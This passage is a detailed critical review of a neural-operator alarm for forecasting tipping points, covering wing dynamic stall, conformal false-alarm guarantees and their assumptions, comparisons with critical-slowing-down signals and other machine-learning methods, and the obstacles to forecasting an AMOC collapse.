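At 5 degrees per time unit, the wing undergoes dynamic stall. When a wing tilts this fast, the air keeps flowing along its surface beyond the usual stall angle, and the lift rises above its usual maximum. A large vortex then forms near the front edge and moves back over the wing, and the lift collapses once the vortex has passed. The angle at which this happens depends on how fast the wing tilts, as in rate-dependent tipping.

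At the false-alarm levels the team tested, all three networks tended to predict that the dynamic stall would happen later than it did. If the prediction is less than one time unit late, the alarm still goes off before the stall, but with less notice than intended. If the prediction is later than that, the alarm goes off after the wing has stalled.

The delay may be partly due to the shortage of data before a fast stall. Tilting the wing from level to 15 degrees takes about 450 network steps at 0.33 degrees per time unit, but only 30 at 5 degrees per time unit. Each faster run therefore supplies far fewer ordinary forecasts for calibration, which widens the safety margin in the threshold and makes the alarm slower to respond. Larger values of α, which permit more false alarms, gave accurate stall times, but the team kept to the three smallest values that their calibration set allowed, for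 consistency with the other tests.

The team describe the method as robust to different rates of change, but they trained new networks for each rate, so these results do not show whether a network trained on slow tilting could forecast a fast stall. They also trained networks on runs that never tip, and on these the RNO and the MNO raised no false alarm at the strictest setting.

Other researchers are looking for signs specific to dynamic stall. UC San Diego's *Dynamic Stall Precursors and Prediction* describes a project to identify the flow patterns that precede stall in detailed simulations, then estimate the probability of stall in a new flow from how closely it resembles those patterns. That approach needs to learn from examples of stall, which the Caltech-led team deliberately did not use.

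### How close is this to a real aircraft?

An airliner with a 5-metre chord, landing at 70 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 23 million, more than 4,000 times the higher of the two values the team tested. Even research described as "low Reynolds number" often uses much larger values than the team's. For example, *The Harmonic Pitching NACA 0018 Airfoil in Low Reynolds Number Flow* (2025) covers a thicker section at 80,000 and 160,000, with a critical angle of 12 to 14 degrees.

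The simulations are closer to the flight conditions of the smallest drones, which according to Sudarsana and colleagues typically fly at Reynolds numbers of 10,000 or less. Even there, the simulated stall may differ from the real one. Sudarsana and colleagues cite earlier work that found no stall in the usual sense at 5,300, although the air did separate abruptly from the wing. From about 10,000 upwards, separated air can reattach further back and enclose a bubble, and lift drops suddenly when that bubble bursts at a high angle. The same review of earlier work describes hysteresis at 5,000, where the wake between 7 and 8 degrees can take different forms depending on whether the angle is rising or falling. The team could not observe this hysteresis in its main runs, which only increase the angle.

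The simulated flow is also effectively two-dimensional, because the team's mesh is only three cells deep along the span and covers 0.002 chords, too thin for the flow to vary in that direction. According to *Biglobal resolvent analysis of separated flow over a NACA0012 airfoil* (2025), the flow around this airfoil at 14 degrees becomes three-dimensional at a Reynolds number between 750 and 1,000. A real wing near stall at either of the team's Reynolds numbers would probably have a more complicated wake than the one the networks learned.

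Using the alarm in flight would also require the full velocity field around the wing, which no ordinary aircraft measures. For the landing airliner, one time unit is about 0.07 seconds, which is too short for a pilot to react but perhaps long enough for an automatic control system.

Design is a more natural use, because engineers who simulate a wing already have the whole velocity field. The present forecast horizon would save them little, since they could simulate one more time unit and watch the wing stall. Transfer between Reynolds numbers would help them more if it held over a wider range, because they could train a network on flows that take little computation to simulate and use it to look for stall in flows that take much more.

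## How far can its alarms be trusted?

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues prove a false-alarm guarantee, but the proof assumes that the calibration losses are independent, and theirs almost certainly aren't. The guarantee also covers only one forecast, while a forecaster who monitors a system makes a new one at every interval. It also doesn't establish whether the alarm responds to tipping or to any conditions missing from the training data.

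### Many losses from few runs

The safety margin in the threshold comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) states it for independent variables that share one distribution. Losses from separate runs can meet that condition, but losses from the same run generally can't, because the system's state in one interval strongly influences its state in the next.

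Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues report how many runs they generated, and their false-alarm levels imply that they took many losses from each run. The table uses their formula with δ = 0.001, their value for the Lorenz system.

| System | Calibration runs | Smallest α with one loss per run | α used | Independent losses needed for that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | at most 4 | 0.97 | about 0.03 | about 4,200 |
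| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 30 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 776 |
| Clouds | 100 | 0.195 | 0.07 | 776 |
| Wing | at most 8 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 315 |

For the clouds, 100 losses would permit an α of 0.07 only if δ were raised to about 0.75, and the guarantee would then hold with a probability of only one in four.

A cloud run has room for about two dozen forecasts before the break-up, but pooling their losses provides less information than using the same number of losses from separate runs. In the extreme case, where all the losses in a run rise and fall together, the 100 runs count as only 100 losses, and the formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 19.5%. The true rate may still be far lower, because correlation between losses weakens the proof but isn't evidence of false alarms.

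Drift undermines the other half of the assumption, that all the losses share one distribution. A network's errors probably grow as the forcing nears the end of the range it has learned. If 2% of forecasts raised a false alarm during the first nine-tenths of the approach to tipping, and 52% did during the last tenth, the average would still be 7%, as guaranteed. A forecaster might forgive false alarms so close to a real event, but those alarms would date the event too early.

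### What statisticians can repair

Conformal prediction normally requires exchangeable data, meaning data whose order makes no statistical difference. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, asked why the standard method often works on time series anyway. They simulated a series in which neighbouring observations shared some of their noise, and found that the shortfall in coverage seemed to grow in proportion to the length of the overlap and to shrink in proportion to the number of observations, n. They then proved a general bound for stationary series. Applied to an alarm, it reads:

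extra false-alarm probability ≤ (τ + L) / (n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)

L is the number of past observations that the predictor uses, and β(τ) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of τ observations. The bound holds for every allowed τ, so one can choose the τ that makes it smallest. With 2,400 losses, a τ + L of 24 and negligible dependence beyond that, the bound on the extra probability is about one percentage point. An earlier bound, in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), scales with the square root of τ/n and would be about ten points.

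So correlation alone might reduce coverage only slightly. But this bound describes an average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have drawn, while the team's guarantee concerns the one set it used. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that dependence also changes how far the coverage from a single set varies from that average. With very strong dependence, the variation may not follow a bell curve.

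The most direct fix would be a version of the original inequality for dependent data. *SCAN* (2026) gives one for a strictly stationary series whose dependence decays exponentially. Barber and Pananjady's bound on β also assumes stationarity, but a system drifting towards a tipping point is by definition not stationary.

For drift there is a different kind of result. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the damage according to how much the data have changed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the limit as

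lost coverage ≤ Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ)

where d is the distance between the distribution of the data, Z, and their distribution after the new observation swaps places with calibration observation i. The w̃'s are weights that the forecaster chooses in advance. If the distance averages 0.05 under equal weights, a nominal 7% could become 12%. Giving more weight to losses from conditions like the present would reduce the bound. But nobody can calculate the distance to conditions that nobody has observed, so the formula explains the risk without putting a number on it.

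Some other methods adjust the threshold as new data arrive. That would be risky here, because a threshold that rises with gradual increases in loss could also rise with the increase that is supposed to trigger the alarm.

### One forecast or fifty

The team write that their proposition "simultaneously holds for all the time steps". This is true in the sense that, if the calibration set is fair, the false-alarm probability at each check is at most α. But the probability of at least one false alarm across all the checks can be much higher.

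The 7% in the guarantee does not limit the chance of at least one false alarm over a series of checks. If each check had a 7% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or 97%, over 50 checks, and 82% over the two dozen that fit into a cloud run. Real checks overlap and are correlated, which probably lowers these figures, and the safety margin lowers them further.

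The team acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They say that for any α above the smallest available, it is hard to avoid forecasting a tipping point if the run is long enough. They add that at the smallest α, false alarms become rarer as the calibration set grows.

One standard fix is a union bound, which divides the acceptable risk among the checks. Keeping the total risk across 50 checks to at most 5% requires α = 0.001 at each check. With δ = 0.001, the team's formula requires about 3.8 million independent calibration losses.

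The method needs this many losses largely because of the inequality the team chose. Its margin is equally wide everywhere on the curve, although an estimate of a very rare event's probability fluctuates much less than an estimate of a common one's. Bartl and Mendelson (2023) prove a version whose margin narrows towards the ends of the curve, in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*. With their version, the number of losses needed grows roughly as 1/α instead of 1/α², although the constants in their theorem are unspecified.

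A much cheaper remedy is to treat the run as the unit:

1. Go through each calibration run and record only its largest pre-tipping physics loss.
2. Set the threshold at the largest of these values.
3. Raise the alarm if a new run exceeds the threshold at any check.

The threshold is too low only if every calibration run stays below the true 1 − α level for whole runs. For n independent runs, the probability of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.05, 135 runs are enough to bring it below δ = 0.001. They replace 3.8 million losses, and the checks within a run can be correlated to any degree. However, the forecaster has to choose one α in advance, whereas the team's inequality covers all values of α at once.

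This calculation is more favorable to the team's strictest alarms than their own theorem is. At the smallest α, their threshold is the largest loss in the calibration set, so it is also the largest of the runs' maximum losses. With 100 comparable cloud runs, the chance that a new run's loss exceeds such a threshold at any point before tipping is about 1 in 101 on average, and we can be 99.9% confident that it is below 6.7%. But the Lorenz alarm has at most four calibration runs, so its average chance of a false alarm during a whole run is at least one in five, although the nominal level is 3%.

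Researchers who build failure alarms for robots already calibrate them on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that successive states within a run are not independent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes the largest deviation over each run before setting its threshold. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) also let the threshold vary with time, because their scores change considerably during a normal run. They use half of the calibration runs to find the typical course of the score and the other half to decide how far above it to set the alarm. A tipping-point alarm could set its threshold in the same way, but vary it with the level of the forcing instead of time, which would account for errors that grow during the run.

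Even this remedy needs calibration runs that are exchangeable with the new run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee holds only approximately when a robot faces a task absent from its calibration runs. The cloud test meets the condition because its runs all follow the same rising carbon dioxide curve and differ only in noise. The condition would fail if emissions rose faster, or monitoring lasted longer, than in the calibration runs.

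Other methods are designed for open-ended monitoring. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) ranks each new observation among all the earlier ones and accumulates evidence when the ranks stay unusually high. In one of its examples, each rank in the top quarter multiplies the evidence by more than 5/4, so 31 in a row pass an alarm level of 1,000. But the ranks are evenly spread before the change only if the earlier observations are exchangeable, and a steady upward drift raises the ranks even without a tipping point.

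### Tipping, or the edge of the training data?

The Lorenz and cloud tests did not establish whether the alarm marks the tipping point or only the moment when conditions go beyond those the network has learned.

A small change to the cubic equation used earlier shows that an alarm of the second kind is possible in principle:

dx/dt = p − x − x³

This system has exactly one equilibrium for every p, and it is always stable, so a slow rise in p can never tip it. Suppose a network learns from runs in which p stays below 0.1. The cubic term is then at most 0.001, and a network that leaves it out and predicts x = p fits those runs very well. If p goes on rising very slowly, the physics loss of its forecast is about x³. Even with a threshold of 0.01, ten times the largest loss in the training runs, the alarm goes off when p reaches about 0.215. This false alarm comes only from the network extrapolating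 badly.

The team's physics check offers some protection against false alarms. Römer and colleagues point out that detectors of unfamiliar data react to any new situation, even one the model can handle. The tipping-point alarm, by contrast, stays silent if the network extrapolates correctly, or if its wrong predictions still satisfy the physical law. Experiments are needed to establish how often it reacts to harmless novelty.

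One wing test seems well suited to checking for false alarms. The wing tilts from level to 10 degrees at the usual rate and back again without stalling. The losses varied much less than in the runs that tip, and the RNO and the MNO raised no alarm at the smallest α. False alarms did occur at the larger values of α, which is unsurprising because such a run contains roughly 600 network steps and so close to 600 chances of a false alarm.

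But the team trained the networks for this test on runs of the same kind, so the test run never left the training range. The test shows that the strictest alarm can stay quiet through a long stretch of familiar, drifting conditions, but it can't show whether the alarm responds to tipping or to unfamiliar conditions.

The transfer tests are more informative. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, physics loss rose slightly near the wake transition and more near the stall, regardless of where the training data ended. The end of the training data cannot explain the first rise in networks trained almost up to the stall, because the wake transition lay within their training range. In networks trained only up to the wake transition, the larger rise still came near the stall, well beyond the training data.

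This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the edge explanation, in which the alarm goes off as soon as the forcing leaves the training range. It is weaker evidence against a version in which errors grow with distance from that range, since the stall is also farther from it. Measurement error from the stronger vortices near the stall could also add to the second rise.

The networks trained at a Reynolds number of 1,000 were tested at 5,000, where the flow was unfamiliar from the start, yet the RNO still gave useful predictions of when both transitions would happen. How much this proves depends on which flow the calibration runs came from. If they were run at 5,000, the alarm threshold already allowed for the network's extra errors there, but if they were run at 1,000, it is much more impressive that the RNO avoided raising alarms too early.

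A better control would test the network outside its training range on a path that is smooth and never tips. The wing simulations could supply one with little extra work. Researchers could train each network on tilts of up to 5 degrees, set the alarm threshold on runs within that range, and then test it on the existing run to 10 degrees and back. They should also test it, with the same threshold, on a run that goes on to stall. An alarm only on the stalling run would show that the method detects tipping, while alarms on both runs soon after 5 degrees would show that it mainly detects the limits of its training. Researchers would need to check the wake for smaller transitions during the run to 10 degrees. The modified cubic equation would provide a cleaner test, because it provably has no tipping point.

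How far the alarms can be trusted matters most to anyone who forecasts a system with a single history. If the forcing in that history has only risen, every forecast starts at the edge of the training data and extends beyond it.

### Choosing the false-alarm level

The wing tests also show that the reliability of the alarms depends heavily on α. Only the smallest value avoided false alarms in the test without a stall, while accurately predicting when the fastest stall would occur required larger values. These were different flows with separately trained networks, but a forecaster facing a new system would not know which one it resembled.

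The team advises choosing α by experiment, using representative runs with known tipping events where these exist. Wing designers can produce such runs by simulating a stall. The climate has no such runs on record, so α would have to come from climate models, and its reliability would depend on how accurately those models simulate tipping. A forecaster who follows this advice therefore needs some tipping events to set the alarm, even though the training data may exclude them.

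## How does it compare with older warning signs and other AI methods?

Most warning methods look for signs that a system is becoming less stable before it tips, while the RNO alarm looks for a forecast that breaks a physical law. It can therefore work on data without noise, and its training needs no example of tipping. But it requires a known law and has needed several runs of the same system in every test so far. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues compared it with the traditional signals only on the cloud data, and did not compare it with any other AI method built for tipping points.

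### Critical slowing down

In the cubic equation used earlier, dx/dt = p + x − x³, a disturbance near the lower state takes longer to die away as p rises towards the threshold of 0.385. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Random noise keeps disturbing most real systems, so the slowing shows up in ordinary data. Each fluctuation lasts longer, which makes successive readings more alike and raises their autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, which raises the variance.

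Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, give formulas for both signals when the noise is weak and has no memory:

variance = σ² / (2λ)

autocorrelation over a time T = e^(−λT)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and λ is the recovery rate, or how fast disturbances die away. For the lower state of the cubic equation, λ is 3x² − 1.

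| Forcing p | Recovery rate λ | Autocorrelation over one time unit | Variance relative to p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the change comes late in the approach to the threshold. At p = 0.1, a quarter of the way there, the variance has risen by only 19%, a rise that a forecaster could easily miss in a short record.

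To get a date from a rising signal, a forecaster has to extrapolate. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain that λ² falls to zero in a straight line near a saddle-node bifurcation if the forcing changes steadily. In the cubic equation, a line through the exact values of λ² at p = 0 and p = 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.34, and a line through those at p = 0 and p = 0.3 puts it at 0.37. Both estimates are too low because the straight-line rule holds only close to the threshold. If p rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the predicted dates are about four and two time units early, respectively, even without sampling error.

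### When the signals fail

Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions that the standard method assumes:

- The system rests in a stable state, and the forcing carries it slowly through a bifurcation.
- The noise is weak and simple.
- The record is accurate enough, and has enough closely spaced readings, to measure the recovery rate.
- The system is close enough to the threshold for a simplified equation to hold, and the forcing keeps moving in the same direction.

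Three of the Caltech-led team's four test systems don't meet the first condition, because the Lorenz system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky waves and the wing's wake all oscillate before they tip. The Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky runs also contain no noise, so they have no random fluctuations to measure.

Fast forcing is another obstacle. Clarke and colleagues simulated a close relative of the cubic equation and varied ε, the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the forcing changes. For each value of ε, they compared 5,000 runs that approached the threshold with 5,000 in which the forcing stayed fixed. They scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that a run heading for a tipping point gives a stronger signal than one that isn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

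Even with the best time window, variance and autocorrelation had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, and a poor choice of window could lower that limit to less than 0.01. Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that, if warming acts over 50 years, ε is 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet.

Spatial signals can help. They measure how much neighbouring places differ at a single moment, instead of following one variable through time. In the simulations, they kept some skill up to an ε of about 1. They stopped working when the places were so closely linked that fluctuations spread across the whole domain, leaving no independent parts to compare. Clarke and colleagues therefore expect spatial signals to suit forests better than ocean circulations.

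Variance can also rise without any loss of stability, since the formula contains σ as well as λ. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a stable process whose noise grew stronger. Forecasters usually measure the trend in a signal with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The variance of this stable process had an average τ of 0.87, higher than in most of Masuda's systems that were approaching a bifurcation.

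Masuda's method, TIPMOC, tries to separate the two cases by the shape of the rise. Near a bifurcation the variance should follow

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the forcing, u_c is the threshold and the other letters are constants to fit. TIPMOC compares this curve with a straight line as each new variance arrives. It raises an alarm once the curve has fitted clearly better three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is its estimate of the threshold.

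In simulations of five models with a bifurcation, TIPMOC detected its approach in at least 96% of runs under standard conditions. It raised no alarm in 200 runs of two systems without a bifurcation. Its estimates of the threshold were much less reliable. Depending on the model, between 21% and 91% fell within a tolerance band set at a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the threshold. Estimates from early alarms also tended to be too low. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, and notes that experimental evidence for such a sharp rise in variance is still limited.

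### The signals on the cloud data

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues calculated variance and autocorrelation for all five variables of the cloud model, after smoothing away the trend, in windows a quarter as long as the run. Autocorrelation rose in none of the variables. Variance rose only for the cloud fraction, which had a τ of 0.89 for variance and −0.33 for autocorrelation. Both signals fell in the two other variables the team plotted.

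A forecaster watching only the variance of the cloud fraction would have had a warning but no good reason to trust it over the other signals. Masuda's example shows that a τ of 0.89 is not convincing on its own.

The speed of the forcing probably doesn't explain the failure. The model's sea surface adjusts in about 50 days, and carbon dioxide takes about 12.4 years to reach 1,300 ppm, so the ratio of the two times, ε, is roughly 0.01. Clarke and colleagues found useful signals at that value with a well-chosen window.

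The noise is a more likely cause. The formulas assume that memoryless noise of constant strength acts directly on the system, but in the cloud test the noise is a random walk in the carbon dioxide level. Its size in ppm is the same at every level, while the effect of carbon dioxide on infrared radiation grows roughly with its logarithm. If the model behaves this way, a fluctuation of 1 ppm has only about a third as much effect at 1,300 ppm as at 400. That alone would cut the variance roughly tenfold and could hide the increase from critical slowing down.

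The test therefore shows that the standard signals fail on these data, which fairly counts in favour of the RNO. It is weaker evidence that they would fail for clouds disturbed by ordinary weather. The team writes that the signals are unreliable "in the systems we study", but reports this test only for the clouds.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Machine learning can pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict which type of bifurcation, if any, a time series was approaching. They generated random pairs of equations with terms up to the third power, searched them for bifurcations and simulated noisy runs. The network learned from the part of each run before the bifurcation. It then assigned probabilities to three common types of bifurcation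 and to no bifurcation.

The approach relies on the fact that, close to a bifurcation, even a complicated system behaves like one of a few simple equations, called normal forms. A large enough library of simple systems should therefore contain the patterns that precede tipping in a system the network was not trained on.

Bury and colleagues tested the classifier on three models and three sets of real records, which came from past climate shifts, a heated tube that starts to hum, and Mediterranean sediments that record losses of oxygen. The classifier clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. On the climate records it did about as well as autocorrelation. The researchers chose all three sets because earlier work had reported critical slowing down in them, so the tests give little evidence of how well the classifier works on records without it.

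*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar classifier, trained on simulations, predicted real transitions, including rapid climate changes and population collapses.

Unlike the RNO, these classifiers need no training data from the system of interest, so a forecaster with one record can use them immediately. But they give a probability instead of a date, and Du Plessis and colleagues warn that they are prone to false alarms on systems unlike those they were trained on.

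### Predicting rate-induced tipping and the threshold itself

Critical slowing down gives no reliable warning when a system tips because its forcing changes too fast. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues studied three small models of such tipping in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (2024). Every run of a given model had the same forcing, so whether a run tipped depended only on the noise. In the simplest model, about 37% of 300,000 runs tipped.

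Variance and autocorrelation changed in much the same way whether or not a run later tipped. Neural networks could tell the two groups apart, with accuracy rising from about 60% at 100 time steps before tipping to 95% at ten. The researchers trained a separate network for each lead time, using tens of thousands of runs from the same model. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) presents a method for the Atlantic's overturning circulation that doesn't need a preset lead time.

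This approach requires a simulator that can be made to tip many times. The RNO needs far fewer runs, and none of them has to tip. But the Caltech-led team did not test whether the RNO could identify which runs with the same forcing would tip because of noise.

*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts the level of forcing at which a system will tip. Its inputs are one measured variable and the record of the forcing. The researchers trained it on 300,000 simulated series from random equations like those of Bury and colleagues. It can handle unevenly spaced readings, which the traditional methods cannot use directly.

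Zhuge and colleagues tested the network on laboratory data. In one experiment, researchers increased the light on cyanobacteria by 23 units a day until the population collapsed at 1,091 units. Three of the seven test series ended at 879 units, about nine days before the collapse. All seven predictions fell between 1,074 and 1,106 units, so each was off by less than one day's increase. The RNO has no comparable result on measured data.

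However, the researchers discarded any simulation that did not tip, so the network was never trained on a run without a tipping point. It can estimate where a tipping point lies, but it has not learned to recognise when there is none, so a forecaster would first need another method to establish whether one exists. Turning the predicted level into a date also requires knowing how the forcing will change, as the RNO's physics check does for the clouds.

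### Reservoir computers

Patel and Ott used a reservoir computer, a large network with fixed, random internal connections. Training adjusts only the output layer, which takes little computation.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues describe several other approaches. Two groups, led by Ling-Wei Kong and Shirin Panahi, trained reservoir computers on a system's behaviour before tipping and supplied the forcing as an extra input. A forecaster can then raise that input beyond the training range and look for a change in the predicted motion. Panahi's group later estimated the hidden forcing from the data, which removes the need to measure it, and the RNO's memory has a similar purpose.

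When a reservoir computer works, it gives more information than the RNO alarm because it predicts what the system will do after tipping. But it has to extrapolate correctly to conditions it wasn't trained on, whereas the alarm depends on the RNO failing in such conditions, so the two approaches are complementary, at least in principle. A forecaster could also check a reservoir computer's predictions against a physical law.

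Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues object that reservoir computers work on fixed grids and are unsuitable for many large spatial problems. Size is a reasonable concern, since the team's own fixed-grid RNN did badly on the flow before the stall. But Patel and Ott's network handled the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky waves, which also form a spatial pattern. The team also never used the RNO's ability to change grids in its tests.

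Zhuge and colleagues raise a different objection, that reservoir computers need measurements of every interacting variable. The objection also applies to the RNO's cloud test, where the network received all five variables.

### Learning from a few examples at the time of use

The newest approach is TipPFN, which Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) present in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. This network receives a new record with up to three example runs, real or simulated, and uses the examples without retraining, much as a chatbot picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It estimates how far the forcing is from the bifurcation, on a scale from 1 at the starting point to 0 at the bifurcation.

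The researchers trained TipPFN on about 3.7 million artificial tasks. Each task embedded a simple tipping system in a larger random one, and the network received only some of the variables. They then compared TipPFN with older methods on 15 datasets. The scores below are AUCs, averaged over several lead times.

| Method | Average of all datasets | Epileptic seizures | Noisy laboratory system | Water flea populations |
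|---|---|---|---|---|
| TipPFN, two example runs | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| TipPFN, no examples | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Rising variance | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Classifier of Bury and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Network of Huang and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Network of Zhuge and colleagues | 0.44 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

TipPFN's advantage depends heavily on the examples it is given. With two examples it is far ahead on average, but with none it is only slightly better than the 2021 classifier. On the seizures and the laboratory system, every method performed close to chance. In further tests, TipPFN did better on the laboratory system when the researchers supplied example runs that tipped.

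TipPFN also had some advantages in the comparison. It received several variables, while the older networks received only one. In the artificial systems, some of the extra variables responded directly to the forcing, which revealed part of the answer. The older networks were designed for at least 500 readings, so the researchers had to stretch windows of 128 or fewer to fit them. When each older method was given a record of the length that suited it, TipPFN still led on six of eight systems. Seven of the eleven authors work at kausable, a company that develops machine-learning methods for complex systems.

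The low score for the network of Zhuge and colleagues is unsurprising, because the benchmark measures whether a run will tip and the network was trained only to predict where tipping occurs. It did well at that task with the cyanobacteria. Because the methods were built for different tasks, a single score can't rank them.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Needs examples of tipping? | Needs known physics? | Handles spatial fields? | Gives a date? | Tested on real records? |
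|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNO alarm, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues | No | Yes, at least one law | Yes, two-dimensional airflow | Yes | No |
| Variance and autocorrelation | No | No | Yes, in spatial versions | Only by extrapolation | Yes |
| TIPMOC, Masuda | No | No | Only through summary statistics | Gives a level of forcing | No |
| Classifier, Bury and colleagues | Simulated, from other systems | No | No | No | Yes |
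| Rate-induced tipping, Huang and colleagues | Simulated, from the same system | Enough to build a simulator | No | No, gives a probability | No |
| Threshold prediction, Zhuge and colleagues | Simulated, from other systems | No, but needs the forcing record | No | Gives a level of forcing | Yes |
| Reservoir computer, Patel and Ott | Not for some transitions | No | Yes, one-dimensional waves | Yes, from the forecast | No |
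| TipPFN, Sevinchan and colleagues | Simulated; runs of the target system optional | No | No | Estimates distance to the threshold | Yes |

A method that gives a level of forcing can also give a date if the forecaster knows how the forcing will change.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues include a table in their paper that compares their RNO with numerical solvers, traditional warning signs, the classifier of Bury and colleagues, and Patel and Ott's reservoir computer. Some of the table's ratings are too harsh on the other methods.

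According to that table, neither the classifier nor the reservoir computer can forecast tipping from pre-tipping data alone. The classifier needs simulated runs known to end in a bifurcation, but it trains only on the part of each run before the bifurcation and needs no tipping event from the system of interest. Patel and Ott's network forecast the Lorenz transition from pre-tipping data, and they needed later data only to measure its error. The table omits the reservoir computers of Kong's and Panahi's groups, although according to the paper's appendix, these train on pre-tipping behaviour.

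The table also rates traditional signals as unable to work on functions. But one of them, spatial variance, is an average over a whole field, so it can be calculated on any grid.

The table lists the RNO as applicable to arbitrary types of tipping point, but the tests do not establish this. If noise tipped the cubic system at p = 0.3, below the threshold, no alarm would go off beforehand, because a forecast that keeps x at its resting value of about −0.79 satisfies the equation exactly and so has zero physics loss. In the fast wing test, which comes closest to rate-induced tipping, the alarm tended to be late.

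The benchmark by Sevinchan and colleagues includes neither the RNO nor a reservoir computer. Masuda writes that direct comparisons among modern warning methods are "largely lacking". Claims that the RNO alarm forecasts tipping points better than these other methods are therefore untested.

Researchers could most easily start with the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky systems, because Patel and Ott's network has already forecast the transitions in both under the same forcing. They could train that network and the neural operator on the same runs, then compare the errors in their predicted tipping dates. The cloud model would allow a wider comparison if researchers added runs in which carbon dioxide levels off before the cloud breaks up. They could then count false alarms as well as dating errors. They should also compare both networks with the simplest alternative, which is to predict the average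 break-up date from earlier runs.

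## Could it forecast a tipping point in the real climate?

The recurrent neural operator could not forecast a tipping point in the real climate in its present form. A real forecast would need a long record of the system before it tips, a physical law that forecasters can check against measurements, a known path for the forcing, and a horizon long enough for people to act. The Caltech-led team had the first three from its simulations and chose the horizon itself, but none of the four is fully available for the real climate.

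The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the far north becomes less salty, less water sinks, so the circulation weakens and brings less salt, which weakens it further. Lohmann notes in *Predicting tipping points* (2026) that some current climate models produce a collapse within the next two centuries under rising carbon dioxide. It is unclear whether those collapses are shifts between two stable states or temporary responses to fast forcing.

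| What a forecast needs | Simulated clouds | Real AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| Record before tipping | 150 runs of up to 20 years | One history, with continuous measurements since 2004 |
| Law to check | Exact mass equation | Conservation of salt, with gaps in the data |
| Path of the forcing | Known | Depends on future emissions and melting ice |
| Horizon | 2.45 years | Probably decades |

### One ocean, one history

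Oceanographers have measured the AMOC's strength continuously since 2004, at a latitude of 26.5°N. In the cloud test, the network warmed up on five intervals of data and forecast seven more, so checking one forecast took 12 intervals. To fit 12 intervals into 22 years, each can last at most 1.8 years, which limits the forecast horizon to at most 13 years. The whole record would then provide one calibration loss and leave no data for training. With a single loss, the team's formula can't guarantee any false-alarm rate below 100%.

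Forecasters could instead train and calibrate the network on climate-model runs and use real measurements only for the warm-up. Each interval could then last 4.4 years, which would extend the forecast horizon to about 31 years. But the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the calibration runs behave like the observed system. If the simulated ocean differs from the Atlantic, the network will make extra errors on real data, which could trigger the alarm.

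Even a good climate model may start in the wrong state. Modellers usually let a model settle under fixed conditions before they add the historical forcing, because simulating the distant past takes too much computing time. Lohmann warns that the simulated tipping point can then depend on how far this starting state was from the one the full history would have produced.

Sea-surface temperature records go back much further, and some researchers use them as a stand-in for the AMOC's strength. These records would give the network more data to learn from, but a forecaster can't use temperature alone to check whether salt is conserved.

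Lohmann calls forecasting a climate tipping point a "zero-shot" prediction problem. Nobody has observed a tipping point caused by greenhouse gases, whereas forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can test their methods on earlier events.

### Checking the salt

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates*, use an ocean model that suggests what a physics check for the AMOC might look like. It divides the ocean into a few large boxes. While the circulation runs in its usual direction, the salt in the northern Atlantic box follows

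V · dS/dt = (q + K)(Sₜ − S) − F · S₀

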